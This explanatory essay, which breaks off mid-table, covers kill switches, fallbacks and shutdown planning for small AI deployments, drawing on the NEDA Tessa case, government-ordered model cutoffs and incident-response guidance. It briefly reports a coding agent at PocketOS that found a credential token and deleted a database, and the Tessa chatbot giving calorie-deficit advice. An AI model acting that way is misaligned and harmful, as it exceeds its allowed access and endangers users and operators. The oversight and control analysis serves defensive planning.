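Staff can do almost anything the system did, if they have the time and know the work. At the office they also need the password to the shared mailbox, some idea of how the assistant files things, and a list of what it has promised to clients. The assistant works overnight, when the staff are off, so somebody has to decide which messages can wait until morning.

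Fixed rules can handle less of the work, but they can start sooner. The library could keep a menu of ten common questions with answers written by the librarian. The office could set its mail program to forward anything with "invoice" in the subject line to the bookkeeper. The library's menu won't make up Sunday hours, but it can still list Sunday hours that have ended if nobody has checked it for two years. Fixed rules also have to run separately from the AI system, because a menu built into the chatbot goes offline when the chatbot is shut down.

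An earlier version is a good fallback when a recent change caused the fault and the operator knows which change it was. The operator needs a saved copy of the old instructions and settings, and the provider must still offer the old model, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in the model's name.

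When a safety check blocks a request to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, Anthropic sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 as a fallback and notifies the user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Using a fallback daily, rather than keeping it for emergencies, lets people notice its faults before an emergency.

A second supplier helps when the first one fails. The operator needs an account with the second supplier, a way to pay, and instructions that someone has tested on the new model. Even when both models come from the same company, Anthropic warns that the new one can reject a setting that older ones accepted, and the software then gets an error message instead of an answer. If the library's chatbot took the Sunday hours from an old web page, a second supplier's model would read the same page and probably make the same mistake.

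The simplest fallback is a notice. Someone should write it beforehand, and whoever uses the switch should be able to post it. For the library, a sentence with a link to the opening hours and a telephone number is probably enough. The office could set up an automatic reply telling clients to call about anything urgent, as long as the mail server sends it and not the assistant. A notice leaves the public to do the work themselves, so it is only useful to people who can get help elsewhere.

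### The helpline and the chatbot Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, withdrew a chatbot while it was closing the human-staffed helpline that might have been a fallback. NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in the year before it closed, or about 190 a day, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

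The helpline was already struggling. It had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers at a time, and contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. More of the callers were suicidal or describing abuse, and the volunteers had no training to handle those calls.

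On 31 March 2023 NEDA told the staff that it would lay them off in June. Four days earlier, they had formally notified NEDA of their vote to unionise. NEDA denied any connection and gave crisis calls, its legal liability and waiting times as its reasons for the layoffs. On the call with staff, the board's chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1".

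Researchers had built Tessa, with funding from NEDA, for a narrower job than the helpline's. It guided people through a several-week course on body image, using replies the researchers had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the work, told WHYY that Tessa did not offer open-ended listening the way the helpline perhaps did.

By then Tessa could also write its own replies, because Cass, the company that ran it for NEDA, had added a generative AI feature in 2022. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about the change, while the head of Cass said the contract covered it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa advised a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a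 day and a weight loss of one or two pounds a week, which can make an eating disorder worse.

NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. But people had complained before. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity reported getting advice from Tessa to eat "healthy" snacks instead of "unhealthy" ones, and Cass removed that text.

NEDA could have considered returning to the version with only prewritten replies, but that version had faults too. In the researchers' own tests, it congratulated a user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal. Cass said the text about snacks was also prewritten, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. After 30 May, NEDA pointed people to a screening tool and a map of resources. It had already been telling people in crisis to contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line. None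 of these offered the conversation many callers had wanted.

On 7 June, Thompson said that closing the helpline and using Tessa were "two separate decisions" that people may have conflated. Michigan Public reports that Thompson also said NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could give callers the human contact they got from the helpline. This is hard to reconcile with the March announcements, including Thompson's email telling volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to Tessa. But if Tessa was never a replacement, the helpline's callers were going to lose their service anyway, and switching Tessa off somewhat worsened an already bad gap in support.

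When Tessa went offline, the helpline had either just closed or had a day or two left, depending on the account. WHYY reports that it closed in May. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, writes that Tessa was to replace the human staff completely on 1 June, and that NEDA withdrew the chatbot less than a week after announcing the plan. NEDA had told its staff and volunteers about it two months earlier, so Morris may be counting from 24 May, when the first news report appeared.

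Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, had asked why NEDA could not run both services, with the chatbot screening users and people taking the harder conversations. That would have cost money NEDA said it did not have, but people would still have been there to answer users on 30 May.

### Failing open and failing closed

Some AI systems check other work, so an operator who switches one off has to decide whether that work continues without the check. The system fails open if the work continues and fails closed if the work stops.

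In an invented example, a bank's fraud model checks 20,000 card payments a day. Twenty are fraudulent, at an average of $400 each. On a normal day the model blocks 16 of the frauds, along with 200 genuine payments. One morning it starts to block 2,000 genuine payments, and the bank switches it off.

If the system fails closed, nobody can pay by card until the model is back on. This protects the bank from fraud but raises the number of angry customers from 2,000 to nearly 20,000. If the system fails open, every payment goes through. The false alarms end, but the 16 frauds that the model used to catch now succeed, at a cost of $6,400 a day. That is about $3 for each genuine payment that the bank no longer blocks, so failing open looks like the better choice.

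Shutdown looks worse if the outage lasts. Criminals test stolen cards, and once they find that they all work, they will try more. Ten times as many attempts would cost the bank $80,000 a day. A fixed rule, such as declining foreign payments above $500, would catch some of the fraud while most customers went on paying, but the bank would need to have written and tested it beforehand. The bank could also hold suspicious payments for staff to review, if it has enough staff.

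The choice may also be hidden in software. When the payment program queries the model and gets no response, it either approves or declines the payment, and a programmer may have chosen that default years ago. The people who use the kill switch might not know what the default is until they use it.

The same choice can arise in the office. If the assistant removes scam messages, switching it off lets them through to staff who are no longer used to looking for them. The office can hardly refuse all mail, so it has to fail open and warn everyone to be careful. If the assistant approves invoices, failing closed is probably better, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money.

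### Twenty staff hours a day

The library's chatbot has 300 conversations a day. If staff need four minutes for each, the day's enquiries take 300 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 staff hours. Four librarians who can each spare an hour would answer 60 enquiries and leave 240 unanswered.

Most of those visitors don't need a librarian. If a notice with a link to the right page is enough for four in five of the original 300, only 60 enquiries remain, which is about as many as the staff can handle. The librarian can estimate this share beforehand by reading a few dozen stored conversations and counting the questions the website already answers.

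Suppose the office has the same volume and the same spare hours. It has no web page that could answer its clients, so its backlog grows by 240 messages a day. If a is the number of messages that arrive each day, m the number that staff can answer and T the number of days off, the total time that clients have spent waiting by the end is:

Total waiting = (a − m) × T² / 2

After two days, 480 messages are waiting, and clients have waited a combined 480 days. After four days, there are 960 messages and 1,920 days of waiting. Doubling the length of the shutdown quadruples the total wait, so treating c as constant understates the harm of a long shutdown. Some clients will give up or telephone, which shortens the queue without necessarily helping them.

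### Losing the ability to work by hand

The staff time needed to cover for the system usually grows. If enquiries increase by 20% a year, 300 a day become 432 after two years, and the 20 staff hours needed to answer them become almost 29. If the staff are also out of practice and take five minutes per enquiry instead of four, they need 36 hours. The people who used to do the work may have left by then, and a manager has little reason to train anyone for a job that the software does every day.

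Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

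HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the six-point fall, so the true effect could be small or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a heavier workload or some other change in the second period could explain part of the difference. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suggested overreliance on AI as a partial cause, according to Rogelberg (2025).

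Two details make the study more worrying for anyone who counts on staff as a fallback. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and the study ended in March 2022, so the decline appeared within about three months. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and kept doing some without AI, but this did not prevent the decline. Sorting email is far easier than spotting an adenoma, and a clerk could probably relearn it in a few days, but that is too slow for an office that has to work by hand tomorrow morning.

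### Shutdowns the operator does not choose

An operator may need its fallback even though its own system has done nothing wrong. Providers retire models, suspend accounts and obey government orders. The notice they give varies from two months to none, as *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service Terms* show, along with the US government's order of June 2026:

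| What happens | Notice to the operator | How long the service is off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic retires a public model | At least 60 days | Until the operator moves to another model |
| Anthropic ends a contract for its own convenience | 30 days | Until the operator finds another supplier |
| Anthropic suspends an account | "Reasonable efforts" at written notice, with no minimum | Until someone resolves the cause, if that is possible |
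| OpenAI removes a customised version of ChatGPT | None required | No stated limit |
| The US government's order of June 2026 | None before the day itself | 19 days |

A retirement is the easiest to plan for, but the warning has to reach someone who will act on it. Anthropic emails customers who use the model directly and tells those who use it through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. If a contractor set up the library's chatbot, the email goes to the contractor. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* shows the effect on small businesses that use its service for connecting apps. Make warned users that any automation relying on either of two older Claude models would fail after that date unless they chose a replacement.

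Suspension is harder to predict. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking its rules, so the library could in principle lose access because a stranger misused its chatbot. Anthropic may also suspend access if the service becomes materially more expensive to provide, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It accepts no liability for what a customer loses as a result, and it does not promise uninterrupted service. In a 2025 services agreement, OpenAI agrees to email customers about an update that materially reduces what its services can do, which is some help to an operator whose chatbot has suddenly got worse.

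The government order covered Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the Commerce Department allowed 90 minutes to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer. At 20 staff hours a day, the library's enquiries would have taken 380 hours over 19 days.

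Few libraries would have noticed this shutdown. The models had been out for three days, only selected partners had Mythos 5, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. An operator could have switched to an older model from the same provider, but that would not have helped if its whole account had been suspended.

One customer described far worse effects. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, the kind of user the order targeted. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That description comes from a litigant, and part of Legion's argument was that it would lose ground to competitors, which is a different problem from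 having no working product.

The people affected by a shutdown may have had no part in choosing the model. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, points out that human resources departments rarely decide which model runs a recruiting assistant, but have to deal with the stalled hiring when it stops. Dunham also quotes Michael Pelosi of Cohere, who thinks an organisation should be the only one with access to its off switch. Pelosi has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with Anthropic, but his point is sound. An operator that runs an openly available model on its own computers does not depend on a provider's permission from day to day. However, it needs someone to maintain the computers, which a small office may find harder than coping with an outage.

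A second supplier may not protect users from a government-ordered cutoff if both suppliers are in the same country. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, told Axios that users would expect future models from OpenAI and Google to carry the same risk of a cutoff (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

The Commerce Department used existing export-control powers. Bills in Congress would give officials more ways to stop a model. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only the largest developers. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, lists another, the AI Emergency Button Act, introduced on 24 September. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Such an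 order would affect an ordinary operator through its provider. With a deadline like the one in June, even a provider that wrote to its customers at once could give them at most an hour and a half's notice.

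## When is a kill switch enough on its own?

An operator can rely on a shutdown-only plan if switching the system off would leave nothing else that needs doing. That is the case when six conditions hold:

1. Harm builds slowly compared with the time to stop.
2. People can undo the system's effects, or the effects are trivial.
3. One control reaches every copy of the system and every channel it works through.
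4. Someone is watching the system and may stop it.
5. Nobody needs the service urgently.
6. No duty outlasts the stop.

A kill switch is still worth having when some of these fail. The conditions only determine whether the operator can safely prepare nothing more.

### What goes wrong without them

A kill switch is enough on its own if the harm done in the time it realistically takes to stop the system would be acceptable. The library could probably accept 60 misled visitors, but the office could hardly accept 900 deleted messages. A warning helps only if something can act on it in time. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of AI agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At five deletions a second, 3.7 steps take about 0.7 seconds, which is enough time for software to block the next deletion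 but too short for a person to do so.

If a system's effects last after shutdown, somebody has to repair them, but a shutdown-only plan doesn't assign that job to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats reversing an agent's actions as part of being able to interrupt it. It assigns responsibility for reverting the effects to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the operator, the platform provider or both. If the office's assistant runs on a vendor's servers but acts on the office's mailbox, the office and the vendor could each expect the other to restore the deleted mail.

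Trivial effects need no repair, but the operator should add up the effects across all users before calling them trivial. An answer that wastes one minute of each visitor's time wastes almost 1,700 hours across 100,000 visitors. Perez thinks existing legal institutions are weak at stopping small harms before they accumulate.

If one control doesn't stop every part of a system, the operator may think the system is off while part of it is still acting. An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that stopping it may mean intervening on each of them. The paper proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the other agents. A small office can't build that, but it can ask its vendor whether closing the assistant's account also stops any agents the assistant has started.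 A control can also miss a channel the system uses, so if the library's chatbot also answered text messages, the tick box on the website might not turn that service off.

People may not use a kill switch even when they can see the danger and are free to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A chatbot's errors are far harder to see, so the operator needs to make a particular person responsible for looking for them.

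Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis. What was missing depended on the kind of system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, people usually had some practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the means were mostly missing. The 80% figure may not apply to ordinary operators, because someone who uses AI for fraud does not want to stop it. The difference between systems is more useful to them, and suggests that a chatbot's operator should first check who has the authority to stop it, while an agent's operator should first check whether the stop control works.

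If people need the service urgently, shutting it down can itself harm them, and staff who know this will hesitate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Whether a need is urgent depends on how long the system will be off. The office's clients might not mind waiting an hour for a reply, but the system could be off for days while staff find the cause of a fault.

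An operator may still have duties after shutting a system down, sometimes with a deadline. An office in the EU may have 72 hours to report a data breach, and Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt money whether or not its chatbot was still running.

The conditions are not fully independent. If the most harm a system could do is trivial, it hardly matters how fast it acts or whether anyone is watching. A tool that suggests colours for slides could act too fast for anyone to intervene, with no one supervising it, and still need only an off switch. But good supervision does not make up for an irreversible action that takes one second.

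### The assumptions behind the off-switch argument

Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with much larger dangers than a faulty chatbot, including human extinction, but they accept that switching a system off is practical and effective in many settings. They say the argument that people can simply switch a system off assumes that people can identify the danger in time, that the danger is confined to components they can reach, and that interrupting it will not create a greater hazard.

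Four of the six conditions apply these assumptions to an ordinary operator. Identifying the danger in time depends on how fast harm builds and whether someone is watching. The assumption that the system is confined to accessible components becomes a stricter requirement that a single control shuts it down, because a librarian with a one-line plan will not know to look for a second switch. The concern that shutdown could create a greater hazard becomes the condition that nobody needs the service urgently.

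The three assumptions concern whether a stop would work, and none of them covers the conditions about lasting effects and duties. Sienicki and Sienicki do observe separately that stopping the source of harm may leave its earlier consequences in place. An operator with no other plan also has to know whether a working stop would be enough.

### Five systems

Three more invented systems help show where the conditions fail. A meeting summariser writes notes of an office's internal meetings and saves them in a folder that only attendees can open. A stock forecaster predicts how much of each product a grocery will sell, and the shop's ordering program buys that amount every evening. A coding agent writes software for a small company and has live credentials, meaning passwords or keys to the systems customers use.

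| Condition | Library chatbot | Meeting summariser | Stock forecaster | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Effects are reversible or trivial | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One control reaches everything | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone is watching and may act | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody needs it urgently | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
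| No duty outlasts the stop | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the summariser meets all six, and this depends on how the office uses it. Its readers were at the meeting, so they can spot mistakes, and any of them can take notes if it is off. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, similarly contrasts summarising internal meetings with carrying out financial transactions, where an agent's error would do more damage. But if the summariser emailed its notes to clients, its mistakes could have lasting effects. If it kept recordings, the office would still have to protect them after shutting it down.

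A kill switch is not enough on its own for the library's chatbot because nobody monitors the chatbot and the plan does not name anyone who may use the switch. The library learns of an error when a visitor complains. The switch would be enough if a staff member regularly read some of the conversations and had permission to use it.

The forecaster only produces numbers, but switching it off doesn't cancel orders that another program has already placed using them. Suppose it predicts that the shop will sell 900 litres of milk a day instead of 90. The ordering program buys 900 litres at six in the evening, and the manager notices and switches off the forecaster at seven. The milk still arrives the next morning, and the shop has to pay for it. If the milk keeps for a week, the shop can sell 630 litres and has to pour away 270. The ordering program might also reuse the forecast the following evening,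 since the manager stopped only the forecaster. IMDA gives a similar example, in which an agent's made-up inventory figure leads to orders that are too large or too small, and warns that obligations such as a contract or sale make an action harder to reverse. If the manager had to approve each order, the same forecaster would probably meet all six conditions.

The email assistant fails every condition. It deletes mail quickly, sends messages that nobody can take back, may keep its access after an administrator disables its account, works at night when the staff are away, handles urgent requests from clients, and can cause a data breach that the office has to report.

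The coding agent does better on two of these, because a developer is often at the keyboard and the company can manage without the agent for a few days. Neither fact helps against a command that takes one second, as PocketOS found when a coding agent deleted its database. Software that the agent has already released to customers also keeps running after the agent stops. GitHub limits this risk with its own coding agent, which can add changes to a separate branch of the code but cannot put them directly into the main one, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions. A coding agent that worked only in this way, with no live credentials, would meet far more of the conditions.

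### How to list a system's reach

The answers in the table depend on each system's reach, which its name and purpose do not reveal. An operator can establish reach by answering six questions:

| Question | Library chatbot | Office email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What can it write to? | Its own chat window | Every folder in the shared mailbox |
| What can it send, and to whom? | Replies to the visitor | Email to anyone, in the office's name |
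| What can it spend? | The provider's usage fees | Usage fees, and indirectly the value of any invoice it approves |
| What can it delete? | Nothing | Any message, including sent ones |
| Which credentials can it find? | None, if it reads only public pages | Any password or reset link that someone has emailed |
| Who acts on its output? | Visitors | Clients, staff, and any other program that reads the mailbox |

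The best place to start is the list of accounts the system uses, because the vendor's description may cover only what the system is supposed to do. As Perez explains, when someone asks a model to send an email, the model produces only a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. The operator should therefore check what each account allows. Access and permission can differ. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system can read posts on a social media site but has no permission to publish any.

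A system that runs on a computer rather than inside one app needs a longer list of capabilities to check. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes running commands, using the network and calling other tools among the capabilities that software should check before an agent uses them. It suggests that a summariser should not be able to send network requests unless someone explicitly authorises it. Such fine-grained controls are still uncommon, and users tend to grant more access than a task needs.

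Operators can easily overlook credentials, such as the token that the coding agent at PocketOS found. To find them, an operator can search for words such as "password", "key" and "token" in the folders and mailboxes the system can read. Email needs particular care because many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link. An assistant that can read the office's mailbox might be able to get into any account registered to that address, unless the website also requires something else, such as a code from a phone.

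The operator has to find out which people and programs act on a system's output, because no settings page lists them. This means asking staff what they do with the output or following a few outputs to see where they go. At the grocery, this would quickly reveal the ordering program.

The list should cover everything the system could do, including things it has never done. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that granting permissions at installation assumes people already know what a program will need, whereas an agent usually chooses its actions as it runs. The office's assistant may have sorted mail for a year without deleting anything, but the permission to delete still belongs on the list.

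The operator can then note how hard each listed action would be to reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends separately documenting actions that only read, make reversible local edits, send messages outside, move money, act under someone's identity, or make changes that are hard to reverse. It also recommends that permissions specify whom they affect, since access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

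Settings can also be wrong, so the operator should test them. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. The office could ask its assistant to delete a dummy message from a folder that should be off limits.

### How reach grows without a new review

A list like this goes out of date when someone makes a change, most obviously adding a tool, without thinking of it as a risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and can then use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve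 payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. A review of the tool alone would have found little wrong with it.

Sharing a password can expand what a system can do beyond what one control can stop, even if nobody adds software or changes the system's settings. Suppose the office's bookkeeper gives the assistant her login for the accounting system so that it can fetch invoices. The assistant can now do anything there that she can. It is also harder to stop, because disabling the login would lock her out too, and the records no longer show which of them made a change.

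When a chatbot gains users, their questions may become more serious as well as more numerous. If the town council linked to the library's chatbot from its housing page, people might start asking it about evictions. A wrong answer could then do someone far more harm than a wasted trip would, so the effects would no longer be trivial.

Shutting down a system can do more harm once the manual service has closed. If the library stopped answering its telephone because the chatbot handled most enquiries, some people might have no way to get an answer while the chatbot was off. This was part of the problem with Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot that went offline as the human helpline was closing. A manager who closes a telephone line to save money may never have seen the chatbot's risk assessment.

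IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which changes should trigger a review. Its examples include changes in the business as well as new models and tools. Operators most need to list changes such as sharing a password or closing a telephone line, because the person making them, unlike someone installing a tool, may not think of the system at all.

### The case for a shutdown-only plan

People who run small organisations have good reasons to prefer a one-line plan, mainly that it saves time. Suppose the library's chatbot develops a serious fault once every two years, and each fault makes 60 visitors lose an hour each. That averages 30 hours a year. A fuller plan that halved the loss would save visitors 15 hours a year. If staff spent more than 15 hours a year writing, updating and rehearsing the plan, it would take more time than it saved.

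A long plan can also be less useful in an emergency, because a librarian who has never opened a 30-page document is unlikely to read it while a visitor is complaining.

Most errors by a tool that can only read information and answer questions are minor. A visitor who gets the wrong opening hours usually loses an hour and a bus fare. Treating every such error as a serious incident would take attention away from systems that can do lasting damage.

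Larger organisations also spend less effort on their least powerful systems. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, gives agents with little autonomy a lightweight review, according to IMDA. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scores its own IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer.

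However, Dayos also relies on human checks. The user who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's actions every two weeks. The company describes the actions in this tier, which include access requests, as fully reversible. That seems optimistic, because someone given access by mistake may read information before the company withdraws their access.

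### The critics' case, and what decides it

Critics argue that the label "low-risk" describes a system's purpose but obscures how much it can access or change. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both sound like modest office tools, but the agency warns that lapses in managing permissions can turn a minor fault in an agent into a catastrophe. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly objects to giving an agent a single autonomy rating, because the same agent can take both trivial and serious actions.

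Ordinary systems still need a kill switch, though some critics reject it altogether. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, calls the kill switch dead and favours containment, which means limiting what a system can do in the first place. But the library still needs a way to stop wrong answers, however little else its chatbot can do. A switch is also most likely to be enough when a system is contained.

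Supporters and critics have little reason to disagree about the meeting summariser or the coding agent. Their dispute matters for systems like the forecaster and the email assistant, which have a modest purpose but far-reaching effects. Most of these cases depend on whether the effects are trivial or reversible and whether one control reaches everything. If both conditions hold, the supporters are usually right, because any remaining weakness is likely to be in how the organisation monitors the system or manages without it. If either fails, the critics are right, even if the system is labelled low-risk.

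The supporters' point about read-only tools is partly correct. New York's chatbot could only answer questions, but a shopkeeper who followed its advice could have broken the law. The forecaster also just produces figures, but another program may use them to spend money. A read-only tool is low-risk if its users can check what it tells them, or would lose little by believing it when it is wrong.

How quickly a system can do harm matters even when an operator can reverse the harm. If the office has a separate copy of its mail, it can restore all 20,000 messages that the assistant might delete overnight, but at a minute each this would take 333 hours. If that happened once every two years, a plan that halved the loss would save about 83 hours a year. Saving time is therefore a reason for the office to write a fuller plan, just as it is a reason for the library to keep its plan to one line.

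## What is the smallest plan that covers the rest?

The library's one-line plan fails only one of the six conditions: nobody watches the chatbot, and the plan does not name anyone who may stop it. A few more lines would fix that. The office's assistant fails all six, and no instruction to staff would be quick enough for its worst faults. An operator can work out what to add by listing what the one-line plan leaves out and choosing the cheapest way to supply each item:

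| What the one-line plan leaves out | Cheapest addition |
|---|---|
| A way to learn of the fault | A link for reporting errors, and a weekly look at some outputs |
| Permission to act | A named person and a deputy who may stop the system without asking |
| A control that works when the model ignores instructions | A stop outside the model, such as a website setting or an account |
| A record of what happened | Logs that the system cannot change or delete |
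| Someone to do the system's work | A notice or contact, written beforehand |
| Help for the people affected | A list of whom to tell |
| A decision about switching it on again | A rule for restarting |

### Making the additions cheap

Even Microsoft relies heavily on people to notice when generative AI fails. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in the company's generative AI services, against 13.7% in its other services. Only 14.5% of the generative AI incidents involved invalid output from the model. Most were slow performance or failed deployments, which should be easier for a monitor to spot than a wrong answer. The generative AI incidents also took longer to resolve than those in other services, and many had to be passed between teams because they began as reports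 from people. The library can avoid that delay by sending reports straight to whoever can switch the chatbot off.

A weekly sample can find faults that nobody reports, but a small random sample often misses them. If 2% of conversations contain a serious error, 20 random conversations will include one only about a third of the time. The librarian can improve those odds a lot by choosing conversations by subject. Suppose a tenth of conversations are about opening hours, and all the errors are in those. One in five of them then contains an error, so a sample of 20 opening-hours conversations has about a 99% chance of including one. This works only for subjects the librarian thought to check, so the sample should also include a few conversations about other things.

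Naming a person and a deputy takes one conversation. The plan should also state that a mistaken stop is acceptable, because someone who expects blame for a false alarm will look for a second opinion before stopping the system.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which advises small businesses among others, recommends logging prompts, outputs, the documents a system retrieved, every action it took and every change to its settings. If full prompts are too sensitive to store, it suggests keeping a redacted version or a hash, a short code computed from the text. A hash can later confirm that a particular text existed, but nobody can read the text from it. The librarian needs to know what the chatbot told people, so redaction suits the library better.

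Poor records can also make a shutdown larger than necessary. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations may suspend a whole system if they can't see how far a fault extends. If the library can tell from its logs that only the answers about opening hours are wrong, it can block that subject and keep the rest running.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a fault can take weeks. The library's fallback therefore has to keep working after the immediate emergency is over, and its prepared notice should not say that the system will be back shortly.

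### Limits set in advance

All seven additions help people notice a fault, decide what to do, stop the system and repair the damage. A second group of measures limits the damage a fault can cause before the system is stopped, even if nobody is awake. These measures include read-only access, limits on spending and speed, delayed deletion, approval for irreversible actions, and backups that the system cannot reach.

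Suppose software outside the model blocks the office's assistant after L deletions in a day. If the assistant deletes r messages a second and the time to stop is T seconds, the number it deletes is whichever is smaller:

Messages deleted = the smaller of r × T and L

Only limits set in advance can reduce harm that happens within seconds. With a limit of 50 deletions, the office loses 50 messages whether the manager takes three minutes to respond or doesn't respond until morning. Without the limit, at five deletions a second, the manager would have to complete the stop within ten seconds to do as well, and no training or clearer plan will make a person reliably that fast.

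Each limit covers a different part of the problem:

| Limit | If the assistant starts deleting everything | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | It deletes nothing | Bad advice that staff follow |
| 50 deletions a day | It deletes 50 messages | A single email that leaks client data |
| One deletion a minute | It deletes 3 messages in three minutes, or 600 in a ten-hour night | A single email that leaks client data |
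| Delayed deletion | Messages stay in a bin for 30 days | A loss that nobody notices for 30 days |
| Approval for each deletion or outgoing email | It deletes nothing without a person's consent | Mistakes that people approve without reading |
| Separate backup | It can empty the mailbox, but staff can restore it | Emails already sent, data already disclosed |

A limit on the number of actions does not help when one action does all the damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command, so no such limit would have stopped it. A delay, a required approval or an access token with fewer permissions could have prevented the loss.

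Approval takes the most staff time. If the office's assistant drafts 300 replies a day and someone spends 20 seconds approving each, approval takes 100 minutes a day. Writing the replies would take staff 20 hours, but by the two-hundredth draft the person approving them may be doing so without reading. The office could require approval only for emails that have an attachment, go to a new address or mention a payment, so that staff can spend longer on each one.

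A limit also has to suit normal work. If the assistant usually deletes 40 messages a day, a limit of 50 leaves some room, but a limit of 41 would stop it on any busy day, and an annoyed colleague might then raise the limit to 10,000. A spending limit on the library's account with its provider protects the budget if someone floods the chatbot with questions, but reaching it also switches the chatbot off, so the library would need its notice ready.

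Some of these measures also appear in incident-response advice. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends switching an agent that is misusing its tools to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions. A manager who does this three minutes into the deletion has already lost 900 messages, which the same restrictions would have saved if applied the week before. For each emergency restriction, the operator should ask whether the system could work under it permanently. Many assistants could, since they don't need permission to delete anything in order to sort mail and draft replies.

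### The GovAI Coalition's template

An operator that wants a fuller plan can adapt an existing one. The template that San José publishes comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies whose facilitation team works at the city. It has three levels of incident:

| Level | Typical incident | Who handles it | What moves it up a level |
|---|---|---|---|
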